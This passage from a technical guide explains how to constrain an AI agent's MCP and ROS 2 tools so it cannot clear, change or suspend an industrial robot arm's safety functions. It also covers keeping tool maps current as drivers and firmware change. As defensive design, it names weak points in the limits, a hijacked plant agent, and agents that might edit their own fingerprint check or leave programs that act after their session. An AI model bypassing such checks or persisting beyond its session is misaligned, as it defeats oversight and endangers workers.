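2. Replace it with a narrower one, such as a `set_lamp` tool whose code can switch only the lamp's output.
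3. Add a gate that the agent can't open, such as a key switch.
4. Require a person who can see the arm to do that step.
5. Accept the path, and write down who accepted it and why.

If one tool fills several cells, the strictest decision applies to the whole tool. A good reason to accept a path is that the call only reads a status. Trusting the model to be careful is a poor reason, because the path will still be there when somebody changes the model.

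A narrower tool needs limits that somebody can write down. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI security when agents control physical systems IAM becomes safety infrastructure* uses the example of an agent that runs a water treatment plant. The agent should have explicit limits: it keeps the reservoir between two levels, never exceeds a set pressure, and asks a person about anything else. If it inherits a general permission to manage water systems instead, an attacker who takes control of it could raise the chlorine to toxic levels.

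### Which cells to take first

The order of the tools depends on each tool's effect and on who can open the last gate that blocks it. Remote control mode counts as an open gate here, because the headless driver needs that mode.

| Order | Effect | Who can open the last gate | Paths in the example cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear, select, change, suspend or feed | The agent or other software, or there is no gate | 7 |
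| 2 | Clear, select, change, suspend or feed | A person at a screen | 1 |
| 3 | Clear, select, change, suspend or feed | A person at the machine | 1 |
| 4 | Trigger | Anyone | 2 |
| 5 | Read | Anyone | 4 |

Within the first group, it makes sense to start with effects that outlast the call, such as the choice of protective field or operating mode. Trigger paths should come earlier if a sudden stop could hurt somebody, for example where the arm carries hot metal.

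### Where to put a limit

An engineer can enforce a limit in seven places. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Place | What it stops | What gets round it in ordinary use | How to check that it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Some unwanted calls | A model that forgets or misreads the instruction | Count forbidden calls over many trials |
| MCP server | Forbidden calls through that server | A second server, or a shell in the client | Send a forbidden call from a script |
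| rosbridge allowlists | Unlisted topics and services through that bridge | Actions, or another bridge | Request an unlisted service |
| ROS 2 security permissions | Unlisted topics, services and actions, program by program | A direct connection to the arm | Run a forbidden request with the server's credentials |
| Driver build | Commands the driver no longer offers | A direct connection to the arm | Take a graph snapshot in every mode |
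| Controller's mode and settings | Commands the controller refuses from any sender | Somebody leaves the mode switched on | Send each command straight to the arm's port |
| Key or wire | Any software command for that function | A key left in the switch, or a makeshift wire | Turn the key and watch the machine; compare the cabinet with the drawing |

Limits close to the robot are harder to bypass but cruder. A key switch can't adjust to the arm's position, whereas code in the MCP server can block movements into the refill strip and allow all others. Most cells therefore need limits in more than one place.

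#### The prompt

Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, tried to make instructions in the prompt harder to ignore. The operator makes a typed entry, such as a hard constraint that robot 2 must take no more jobs. A server checks the entry's format and places it at the top of every later prompt. The agent can read these overrides but cannot change or delete them.

However, nothing compares the model's plan with the override. A model that ignores a hard constraint can still send the call.

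The researchers ran nine models through eight simulated scenarios, with and without overrides. In one scenario, the model had to avoid assigning a task in a sealed room. Four models scored zero without the override. With it, three of them completed 75% of the tasks, the best result of any model in that scenario, and the fourth completed 50%. In another scenario, several robots had to move each piece of cargo together. With the override, two models rose from 0% to 100%, but three got worse, including one that fell from 100% to 0%.

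The experiment compared a typed override with no instruction at all, so it can't show that a typed override works better than an ordinary sentence. The paper is also inconsistent about how long a constraint lasts. In one passage it stays until the operator lifts it, and in another it also ends when the job is complete. An engineer who used an override to keep the arm out of the strip would need to know which is true.

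#### The MCP server

Code in the server can refuse a call regardless of what the model intended. The ROSClaw validator, for instance, stopped every forbidden action in its tests. hieutachi's *rosbridge-mcp* is a simpler version, with 11 tools and a read-only mode that rejects published messages, action goals and every service call outside a fixed list of queries. The mode is off by default, and the `get_connection_status` tool reports whether it is on.

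The read-only mode also rejects `cancel_action_goal`. If the agent sends the base on a long drive and somebody then restarts the server in read-only mode as a precaution, the agent can no longer cancel the drive. Anyone who blocks commands as a group should check whether the group includes a command that stops the robot.

*Amazing ROS 2 MCP* has a dry-run mode, a speed cap and a list of blocked topics. Blocking topics does little to prevent commands that clear a stop, since most of those are services. A list of blocked items also permits anything its author forgot, which a list of allowed items would block.

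An engineer can also put a separate program between the client and the server. PolicyLayer's *list_ros2_services* describes one that can allow, deny or rate-limit each tool, or hold its calls for approval. A single rule for all `call_service` calls would be too coarse, because the same tool can read a battery level or release the brakes. A limit of ten calls a minute doesn't help much either, because one call is enough to release the brakes.

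#### The rosbridge allowlists

The launch file for rosbridge accepts lists of permitted topics, services and parameters. Since May 2026 it has also had separate lists for publishing and subscribing, according to ROS Index. All of these lists are empty by default, and an empty list has traditionally meant that rosbridge checks nothing, according to a ROS changelog. Rosbridge also doesn't check who is connecting, according to 3we's *rosbridge guide*.

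Filling in the lists still leaves gaps:

- The launch file has no list for actions, although ROS documents a field for one in the underlying code. An agent might be refused the `brake_release` service and still get the brakes released through the driver's helper program, which takes its orders through an action.
- A service list can admit more than it names. A user reported on GitHub that setting one also admitted every service of rosapi, a companion program that answers questions about the ROS system. One of those services, `set_param`, manages parameters. The report concerned ROS 1. A November 2025 fix stopped the ROS 2 version from adding these services to an empty list, which suggests that it still adds them to a list with entries.
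- An August 2026 fix changed how rosapi handles an empty parameter list, so the same launch file may behave differently after an update.

The log is weak evidence that a list is working. Rosbridge records a warning only when it refuses a request, so a log without warnings may mean that every request was permitted or that no list was in force.

A second bridge can also bypass the lists. Engineers often install foxglove_bridge to view sensor data. According to ROS's *foxglove bridge*, its own allowlists admit everything by default, and it listens on all of the computer's network connections unless somebody changes the address. *Amazing ROS 2 MCP* doesn't use rosbridge. For a new cell, a bridge with stricter defaults would be a better start. *ROS2 Connect* (2026) describes one that exchanges no data until the client authenticates, and then forwards only listed topics, services and actions.

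#### ROS 2 security permissions

ROS 2 can also limit what each program may do, including the bridges and MCP servers. *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) describes policies that list the topics a program may publish or subscribe to, the services it may request and the actions it may call. ROS 2 denies everything else, and an explicit denial overrides a permission. A policy could therefore let the MCP server in the example cell request `get_safety_status` but not `brake_release`.

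Permissions are granted by name, regardless of a call's arguments. The same service switches the lamp and the scanner's field, so a policy has to allow both or neither. Each policy applies to an enclave, a group of programs that share permissions, so the MCP server needs an enclave to itself. White and Fazzari discourage wildcards, because a pattern meant for topics and services might also grant access to actions with similar names.

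These features are off by default, according to ROS. An engineer has to set `ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE` to "true" and `ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY` to "Enforce". Nav2's *ROS 2 rclcpp + rcl* documents that any other strategy value, including "enforce" in lower case, makes ROS 2 permissive. A program with faulty security files then starts without protection. Both variables also have to be set in each terminal that starts a program.

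ROS's *Setting access controls* includes a simple test. The tester takes a demonstration program that has permission to publish on a topic called `chatter` and restarts it with the topic renamed. The program should fail to start. For a similar test in the example cell, the tester would write a short program that uses the MCP server's credentials to request `brake_release`.

ROS 2's tools can write a policy from the running system, as *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* shows. This saves typing, but the policy allows every connection the programs already had, so somebody has to compare it with the map and delete lines. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), teams often go without security entirely because of the work of configuring it and managing certificates. The survey also cites research from 2022 that found three design flaws that could let a program keep access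 it should have lost.

A fixed list of tools can't adjust to what the robot is doing, but the monitor for ROS 2 actions described in *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) can. On a simulated mobile robot with an arm, it let the base drive only while the arm was in a safe position, and it rejected new arm movements while the base was driving. The monitor covers only the traffic that the launch files route through it. Once the robot has accepted a goal, the monitor has to request a cancellation to stop it, because hiding the goal's progress messages doesn't stop the robot.

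#### The driver, the controller and the wiring

An integrator can leave the dashboard client and the helper program out of the driver's build or start-up files, so that no ROS 2 program can call them. In the example cell, this would also remove `get_safety_status`, which the dashboard client provides. It would not affect a server that connects directly to the arm.

The arm's controller can block commands from every sender. For example, disabling the dashboard server closes its port to the whole network but leaves the primary interface open. Remote control mode is a weaker limit in a headless cell because it stays on there.

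A limit set by a key switch or a missing wire doesn't depend on software, but people get round it. They leave the key in the switch, or fit a temporary wire to get through a shift and forget to remove it.

### Whether an agent may clear a stop

A common rule is that an agent may trigger a stop but never clear one, because a needless reset can injure somebody, while a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes. A manual reset also requires looking into the danger zone, which the agent in the example cell can't do. In the calculation with invented figures, letting the agent send the reset raised the estimated number of dangerous restarts from 0.04 to 0.4 a day.

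On a robot that resumes automatically, selecting a smaller field can end a stop. The map records that effect as "select", so the rule, taken literally, doesn't cover it. The rule should cover every path that can end a stop, regardless of its label in the map.

#### The case for automatic recovery

Under this rule, a plant that runs unattended at night can lose hours of production. If loose packaging drifts past the scanner at 2 a.m., the cell stands idle until the first shift arrives at 6. If this happens twice a week, the plant loses eight hours of production. Staff then have a reason to wire up their own automatic reset, which is worse than a designed solution. Some robots, such as MiR's, already use automatic resets.

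But an unattended plant isn't always empty. Many of the people who go in at night are technicians responding to a stopped machine, so a risk estimate based on the average number of people in the building would be far too low for the minutes after a stop. The comparison with MiR is also limited, because on those robots the safety system determines when to resume, using its own scanners, and no agent is involved.

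#### When stopping is the hazard

The permissive half of the rule also needs care, because stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026, *Physical AI Safety*). An arm that halts while pressing a part into a machine might keep somebody's hand pinned there. Gill-Lakhowal recommends approving in advance how each action should end, then withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random moments and comparing its behaviour with the plan.

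Attackers can also exploit stops. The Robot Report cites research in which a single manipulated image froze a robot's decision-making, and argues for containing the affected part of a system without needlessly stopping a whole fleet.

The agent should therefore have a normal stop, which brings the arm to a controlled halt and keeps its power on. `power_off` and `shutdown` can be less safe, though they may look safer, because the arm then needs a full restart, possibly with somebody trapped under it. The agent can reasonably resume after its own normal stop, as long as no safety function has stopped the arm in the meantime.

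#### Designs in between

Several designs let the agent ask for a reset without deciding on it:

- The agent reports the cause of the stop, and an operator looks into the cell and presses the reset button.
- Everyone who enters a fenced cell takes a key from a panel, and the safety controller blocks any restart until all the keys are back.
- Separate safety-rated sensors cover every place inside the fence where a person could be, and the safety controller accepts a reset only when they are all clear.
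- The safety controller accepts one such reset at reduced speed, and a second stop within the hour needs a person.

If sensors are used to prove that the area is empty, their signals must reach the safety controller by a route the agent can't affect, and the agent must not be able to select the sensors' detection fields.

Coverage is the other weak point. Take the same invented figures, with 20 stops a day and a person within reach after 2% of them. Assume that the agent always asks for a reset and that 1% of those people are in a blind spot:

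20 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.004 dangerous restarts a day

That is one every 250 days, a tenth as often as with an operator who skips one check in ten. If blind spots hid 10% of the people, the advantage would disappear. A tester can look for blind spots by placing a test object wherever somebody might stand, kneel or lean, and requesting a reset each time.

The ban on clearing stops is better for a cell that people can walk into, like the example cell, because the scanner can't show that the whole area is empty. Automatic recovery can be justified in a fenced cell with complete coverage, as long as the safety controller makes the decision.

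### The example cell after the decisions

The engineer applies the five options to the six tools. The last column covers any other program that can connect directly to the arm's dashboard port or use the driver.

| Path | Decision | What enforces it | Open to other software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `set_io` to the scanner's stop | Replace with `set_lamp`; keep the wide field active | The wire to the scanner is gone | No |
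| `set_operational_mode` to four functions | Remove; fit a key-operated mode switch | Key switch on the safety inputs | No |
| `load_program` to the limits | Remove | ROS 2 permissions | Yes, with the key set to manual |
| `brake_release` to three functions | Require a person at the pendant | ROS 2 permissions | Yes, while remote control is on |
| `move_arm` to two functions | Replace with `move_to_station`; accept | Server code that accepts only stored positions | Yes |
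| `get_safety_status` to four functions | Accept, because it alters nothing | Nothing | Yes |

`set_lamp` still calls the driver's service for ordinary outputs. ROS 2 permissions can't restrict that service to one output, so the server's code enforces that limit. Removing the wire protects the scanner if the code fails.

None of the original six tools could stop the arm, so the engineer adds `stop_arm`, which cancels the current movement and leaves the driver running. The revised map has a column for this normal stop. It omits the columns for reset, mode activation and holding brakes because they no longer contain any paths.

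| Tool | Normal stop | Emergency stop | Scanner's protective stop | Speed, force and space limits | Enabling function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_safety_status` | – | Read (D) | Read (D) | Read (D) | Read (D) |
| `set_lamp` | – | – | – (D) | – | – |
| `move_to_station` | – | – | Trigger, gated (A) | Trigger, gated (D) | – |
| `stop_arm` | Trigger, gated (A) | – | – | – | – |

Six of the original 15 paths remain, plus the new one. The agent can read and trigger safety functions, but it has no known path to clear, select, change, suspend or feed one. The only event in the fault tree that it can still cause is a movement of the arm. The arm can now restart next to a worker in the strip only if the scanner also fails.

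The changes have drawbacks. The arm stops every time somebody refills the tray, and an operator who has to reset it often is more likely to do so carelessly. A selector switch beside the tray could activate the narrow field during refills, if its parts had the required performance level, but the worker might then forget to switch back. Staff also need a way to free a trapped person without the agent, and they have to know that the pendant can't move the arm until somebody takes the arm out of remote control.

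### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer should be able to check the decisions without relying on the engineer's word. The useful evidence is:

- the maps from before and after the decisions, with a name and a reason for each accepted path
- a record of the refused calls, with the date, the software versions and the state of every gate
- the security settings of each running program, the signed permission files, the launch settings of every bridge and a list of open ports
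- the wiring drawing, compared with the inside of the cabinet, and a list of who holds the keys
- the approved way for each movement to end, with test results that include how long a withdrawn authorisation takes to reach the arm.

It also helps to watch a test, with the usual precautions for releasing the brakes. The tester requests `brake_release` with the MCP server's credentials, then sends the same command straight to the dashboard port. In the example cell, the first attempt should fail, and the second should succeed while remote control is on. If both fail, the cell differs from the map, and the reviewer should find out how before approving it, even though it may look safer than expected.

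## Keeping the map current when drivers, firmware and tools change

An engineer approves the map for particular software versions, settings and wiring, and all of these change during a robot's life. A driver update can give an agent new commands even if nobody changes its tools.

### One driver package in 2026

The ROS 2 driver for Universal Robots arms keeps its dashboard services and messages in a package named `ur_dashboard_msgs`, which has a separate branch for each ROS 2 release, such as Humble, Jazzy and Kilted. According to Universal Robots' *ur_dashboard_msgs*, the Jazzy branch had five releases in 2026 up to November, and two of them list changes.

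| Release | Date | Listed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7.0 | 13 January | None |
| 3.8.0 | 9 April | Services for more dashboard commands; new PolyScope X commands; safety status as a number |
| 3.9.0 | 11 September | Support for PolyScope X 10.14; a safety status for "IO plane stop" |
| 3.10.0 | 20 October | None |
| 3.11.0 | 13 November | None |

The April release matters most for the map. An older edition of the driver's ROS documentation lists 31 dashboard services, and the current one lists 40. The ten additions include `get_safety_status` and `set_operational_mode`, which can suspend the scanner's protective stop in the example cell. An agent with the general `call_service` tool could use both as soon as somebody installed the update, even though its tool definitions stayed the same. Before the update, it could already send the mode command as text through `raw_request`, which is on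 both lists, but only if it knew the wording. Now it can find the named service by requesting a list of services.

The September release added a status value for a new safety function. Universal Robots' *I/O Planes* describes an invisible plane that stops the arm until a signal on a safety input mutes the plane. An integrator who uses one adds a column to the map. If somebody wires an ordinary output to the muting input, `set_io` can mute the plane.

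The Kilted branch received the same status value in July, two months before Jazzy, and Humble's changelog still doesn't list it. Two cells with identical arms and up-to-date drivers could therefore report the same stop differently if they run different branches.

### One driver name, several interfaces

The other September change concerns PolyScope X, which has no dashboard server. According to Universal Robots' *PolyScope version compatibility*, the Robot API has replaced it since version 10.11. The driver's dashboard client can use either interface, so the same service name can lead to different software with different gates.

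Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 10.14.x* (2026) lists the calls added to the Robot API in August. One changes the operating mode and doesn't require remote control. Another shuts the robot down and requires remote control, whereas the older dashboard server also accepts a shutdown in local control. A third closes safety warnings on the pendant but leaves the stop in force.

ROS still marks `set_operational_mode` as working only with PolyScope 5. If the September driver connects this service to the new call, the service could change the mode of a PolyScope X arm, on which it did nothing in August. The changelog is too brief to show whether the driver makes this connection, so an analyst with such an arm would have to test it.

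Some routes to the arm don't use the driver. Universal Robots' *ROS 2 integration paths* explains that PolyScope X has had ROS 2 built in since version 10.7, with services that control the arm's inputs and outputs. The built-in version works only with systems on the same ROS 2 release, and it moved from Humble to Jazzy in May 2026. In a cell that runs Jazzy, that update could make a second version of `set_io` available on the network.

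The map entry "Universal Robots ROS 2 driver" is too vague. It should name the branch, the driver and library versions, the arm's operating software and the interface that receives the commands.

Documentation is a poor substitute for this record because the sources are inconsistent. ROS Index lists the same 25 service types for every branch, including one for downloading support files that isn't in the Humble or Kilted changelogs. The current service list gives `update_program` a type that isn't among those 25. Universal Robots' *ROS INTERFACE*, an older edition of that list, gives a different type for `download_program`. It also includes a `popup` service that is missing from the current list, although the package still contains its type. A graph snapshot would show whether the driver still offers `popup`.

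### What to record

A fingerprint records everything the map depends on in a form that a program can compare. For each file, it stores a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Agent's tools | Hashes of the exported tool definitions and the server's code; client version and built-in tools |
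| ROS 2 | Every service, topic and action with its type; hashes of the definition files |
| Driver | Branch, driver and library versions, launch settings |
| Arm and scanner | Software versions, open ports, programs stored on the arm |
| Safety configuration | Checksums of the arm's and the scanner's settings |
| Permissions | Hashes of the signed ROS 2 permission files and the bridges' allowlists |
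| Wiring | Revision of the drawing; date of the last look inside the cabinet |

The language model isn't in the table because the map doesn't depend on it. Wiring is the weakest entry because a program can compare the revision number of a drawing but can't find a temporary wire that somebody has added.

#### ROS 2 type hashes

ROS 2 can do part of the comparison itself. Since its Iron release in 2023, it has calculated a type hash for each message, service and action type from the names, types and order of its fields. If two programs use different versions of a message, the hashes usually differ. In Jazzy, `ros2 topic info --verbose` shows the hash for a topic.

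The type hash doesn't cover comments, default values or named constants. ROS messages normally use constants to label the possible values of a numeric field. If Universal Robots added the I/O plane stop as a constant, the type hash stayed the same in September, and comparing type hashes alone would have missed the new safety status. A hash of the definition file would have changed. Cells that still run Humble need file hashes anyway, because Humble has no type hashes.

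#### Safety configuration checksums

The checksum of a safety configuration shows whether anyone has changed a limit, an input assignment or another safety setting. Checking it by hand is an established practice. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Applications*, part of a manual for safety controllers, requires a manual check of the safety signature after every application download. Universal Robots' PolyScope X displays the checksum on screen.

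A different checksum doesn't show which setting changed, so the engineer also needs the full printout. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration*, the password unlocks all the safety settings together, so a technician adjusting one limit could alter another by mistake.

The checksum can also change during normal work. According to Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 10.13.x* (2026), each program carries its own safety configuration, and loading a program no longer requires the safety password if somebody has approved that configuration. An agent with `load_program` might therefore choose among approved sets of limits, which is a "select" effect. A single checksum isn't enough for such an arm, so the engineer should record one for every stored program and compare the active checksum with the recorded one before each job.

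#### Other makers

Doosan Robotics' *CDRFLEx.set_safety_mode* describes a function that sets the safety state in the robot controller. The manual that contains it has seven versions, so the fingerprint should include which one the analyst read. The next person can then compare that version with the current one.

SICK updated the interface repository for its scanner driver in August 2026. The README still describes only data from the scanner, so the map's "read" entry for that driver can stay.

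Machine-readable descriptions make this work easier. Universal Robots has published one for the Robot API since June 2026, according to its *Changelog*. A script can compare two versions and list every new call.

### Comparing fingerprints and withholding tools

The procedure adapts ordinary configuration management:

1. Save a fingerprint when the engineer approves the map.
2. Calculate a new one whenever somebody builds the software, and again each time the cell starts.
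3. For every difference, find the changed part in the graph. Follow the links backwards to the tools that use it and forwards to the safety functions it can reach.
4. Withhold those tools until somebody has reviewed the affected cells.
5. Save the new fingerprint with the reviewer's name and the reason for the decision.

Checking at start-up catches changes that never went through a build, such as an arm update that a technician installed from a USB stick. If a changed part is missing from the graph, such as a new service, the check should withhold every tool that could call it.

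Withholding a tool can be dangerous. If a driver update affects `stop_arm` and `move_to_station`, blocking only `stop_arm` would leave the agent able to start a movement but not stop it. Withholding all the movement tools and keeping `stop_arm` available is safer. An agent that loses `get_safety_status` should finish or abandon its job, because it can no longer check whether a stop is active.

The check should run outside the agent's reach, for example in a program between the client and the MCP server. Otherwise, an agent with a shell on the same computer might edit the saved fingerprint to finish its job. If the check can't calculate a fingerprint, it should allow only the stop.

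### One update of the example cell

Suppose the engineer approved the example cell with release 3.8.0 of the driver on Jazzy and now wants to install 3.9.0. The agent has the four tools from the revised map: `get_safety_status`, `set_lamp`, `move_to_station` and `stop_arm`. The arm runs PolyScope 5. All four tools call the driver, so the start-up check would withhold movement altogether if somebody installed the update directly.

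In this invented example, an engineer installs the new version on a test computer and compares its source code with the old version's. Only the dashboard client and its messages differ.

| Difference | Cells it touches | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New value for the safety status | Four read cells of `get_safety_status` | Withhold until the server handles it |
| New service for downloading support files | None; no tool calls it | Keep it out of the MCP server's permissions |
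| Code for PolyScope X 10.14 | Four read cells, since the same program serves PolyScope 5 | Repeat the status tests |
| Arm software, safety checksum, permissions, wiring | No difference | Keep the existing entries |

The MCP server translates status numbers into words and returns "normal" for any number it doesn't recognise, so it would report the new status value, an I/O plane stop, as normal. The engineer changes this default reply to "unknown, treat as stopped" and tests it by sending the new number from a small test program.

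The cell has no I/O planes, so this mistake couldn't have hurt anyone yet. If an integrator adds one later, the safety checksum will change and the check will require another review. The engineer can now release `get_safety_status`. Its entries are still "read", and the other three tools' entries haven't changed.

### What a comparison misses

#### The same name with different behaviour

A command or signal can keep its name and type while its meaning changes. PROFIsafe, a safety-rated industrial network, carries status signals from a Universal Robots arm to a safety controller elsewhere in the cell. Universal Robots' *Changes to PROFIsafe 5.25* explains that most of these signals changed polarity in version 5.25. A 0 in the "safeguard stop" signal now means the robot has stopped, and a 0 in "robot moving" means it is moving.

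If a tool reads these signals with the old rules, it could report a moving arm as stationary. Comparing signal names would not reveal the problem, but the version number does change. The engineer should therefore assume that a new version of the arm's software affects every cell in the map that depends on the arm, until release notes and tests show that some are unaffected.

Updates to the libraries a driver uses can also change how the robot behaves. ROS lists six releases of the Universal Robots client library between February and May 2026. One entry from March reads "If no new commands are received, halt". This could change what the arm does when the agent's connection fails mid-movement, even though the driver's service names stay the same.

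#### New commands behind an old tool

Pass-through interfaces gain abilities whenever the system behind them does. Version 10.14 added functions to the arm's script language that can power the arm on, release its brakes and start a program when the arm is in remote control. A tool that sends scripts to the arm could use the new functions immediately.

The same version introduced logic programs, which run in the background and keep running during a protective stop or an emergency stop. They can start automatically whenever the controller powers on. They can't move the arm directly, but they can release the brakes and start the main program in remote control. An agent that can put programs on the robot might leave one behind that acts after its session has ended, so the fingerprint includes the programs stored on the arm.

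#### Tool lists that change during a session

An MCP server can add, remove or rewrite tools while the agent is working, after the start-up check has passed. In the 2025 editions of the Model Context Protocol, a server could declare that it would notify clients of such changes. The notice, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, contained no details, so the client had to request the tool list again. The protocol recommended the notice but did not require it. A new edition came out in July 2026, so the analyst should check which edition the cell's client and server use.

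A notice would be weak protection in any edition, because it comes from the same server whose tools have changed. The program between the client and the server can instead keep a copy of the approved definitions, compare every new list with it and refuse calls to tools that differ. This still misses changes to the code behind an unchanged definition, so the server should run from a fixed, read-only package on a computer in the cell. If another company hosts the server, it can change the code at any time.

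#### Defects that were there all along

A map can turn out to be wrong even when nothing in the cell has changed. Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (March 2026) warned users of software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 that some services kept running although the screen showed them as disabled, and that some accepted remote commands while a person was controlling the arm from the pendant. The company had found the defect in its own tests and knew of no incidents. It rated the probability of harm as low, partly because somebody first had to open the network ports by hand.

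In the example cell, the headless driver already keeps remote control on, so the map wouldn't change. In a cell that relied on local control, the analyst would have to treat that gate as open for any service the notice might cover, because the notice doesn't list the services. Six paths in the original map depended on that gate.

Comparing fingerprints would not have revealed the defect, because neither the software nor the settings had changed. Version 5.25.1 fixes it. To catch such defects, someone has to subscribe to the makers' safety notices and compare each one with the recorded versions.

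### Which tests to repeat

When any link or gate on the tested path changes, a "T" in the map goes back to "D" or "A" until somebody repeats the test.

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Tool definitions or server code | Every refusal in the server, such as `move_to_station` with a position that isn't stored |
| Driver or library | Each path through the changed part; `stop_arm`; a lost connection during a movement |
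| Arm software | Every command the controller should refuse, in each mode and after each kind of stop |
| Safety configuration | Each changed function, at and just beyond its limit |
| Permissions or launch settings | `brake_release` with the MCP server's credentials; an unlisted service through each bridge |
| Wiring, scanner or input module | Each ordinary output while somebody watches the safety inputs; the test cylinder in every field |

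After an update, the commands that the agent should be refused need the most attention. If the update opens one of them, the cell keeps working normally, so there is no failed job to alert anyone, as there would be if the update broke a command the agent uses.

Software updates can close paths as well. Version 10.14 closes network port 80 on the arm by default, so add-ons that need the port are unreachable until an administrator reopens it. An administrator might reopen it for one add-on and also restore access for every other program that uses it. The engineer should repeat the port scan after the update and again after anyone reopens the port.

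As of version 10.14, the arm's simulator lets a script simulate a fault in the safety system and then clear it, so a tester can check which tools work during the recovery without a real arm. Tests of brakes, wiring and stopping distance still need the robot.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Machinery must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to the software or its configuration, legitimate or not. For five years after each upload of safety software, the machine must keep a log of interventions and of the versions uploaded after it was sold. National authorities can request the log to check that the machine complies.

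The fingerprint and the legal log share some information, but neither can replace the other. An MCP server probably isn't safety software under the regulation, so a complete log might contain nothing about a new tool. Universal Robots added basic audit logging to PolyScope X in May 2026, but an integrator would have to check whether it records enough.

The regulation also defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after the machine was sold or put into service, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that make changes to the safety control system necessary, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery.

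A routine driver update is unlikely to meet this definition. Connecting an agent to an existing cell might meet it if this creates a new hazard and the engineer has to add a protective device to the safety circuit. Removing the dangerous tools would avoid the hazard and probably the legal question. The fingerprint and the two versions of the map would help a lawyer or assessor decide, because they show what changed and which safety functions the change affected.

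The Cyber Resilience Act, (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Under the act's own definition, a substantial modification is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose.

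One of the later duties requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, which would make the map easier to maintain. Version 10.14 combined security fixes with logic programs and new remote commands, so a factory that wanted the fixes had to review the new commands too.

### Who owns the map and what upkeep costs

The map needs one named owner who can withhold a tool without asking the production manager. The person responsible for the cell's risk assessment is a sensible choice, because the map's columns come from that assessment. The owner also needs a deputy, because if the cell stops at night and nobody is available to review the stop, staff have a reason to disable the check. A developer who changes a tool should not approve the change alone.

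Maintenance staff have to be part of the process, because a mechanical repair can force a permanent software change and a review of the map. On UR20 and UR30 arms made before April 2026, technicians must install newer software before they fit certain replacement joints. On PolyScope X, nobody can then go back to a version older than 10.13.

There seem to be no published figures on how much work it takes to maintain such a map, but the number of releases gives some idea. PolyScope X had three releases between January and August 2026, the dashboard package had five by November, and the client library had six in four months. That makes 14 releases for one make of arm, not counting the scanner, the MCP server or ROS 2 itself.

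With invented figures, suppose each comparison takes half an hour, and five of the 14 releases need four hours of review and four hours of tests on the robot:

14 × 0.5 + 5 × (4 + 4) = 47 hours a year

Ten identical cells could share the comparisons and reviews, but each would need its own hardware tests. The total would be 7 + 20 + 10 × 20 = 227 hours, about half the time ten separate maps would take. Giving the agent fewer tools would also reduce the work, because fewer updates would affect a path.

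A factory can save more time by updating less often. Universal Robots plans to support version 5.26 of its older operating software until the end of 2027, and the March defect did not affect its long-term support software. But support for the earlier long-term version, 5.12, ended on 31 December 2025, according to Universal Robots' *End of Support Notification* (2025). The driver may also force a change, since according to ROS a future release might remove headless mode, which the example cell uses. For a cell like this one, two planned updates a year would be reasonable, with urgent safety and security fixes in between.
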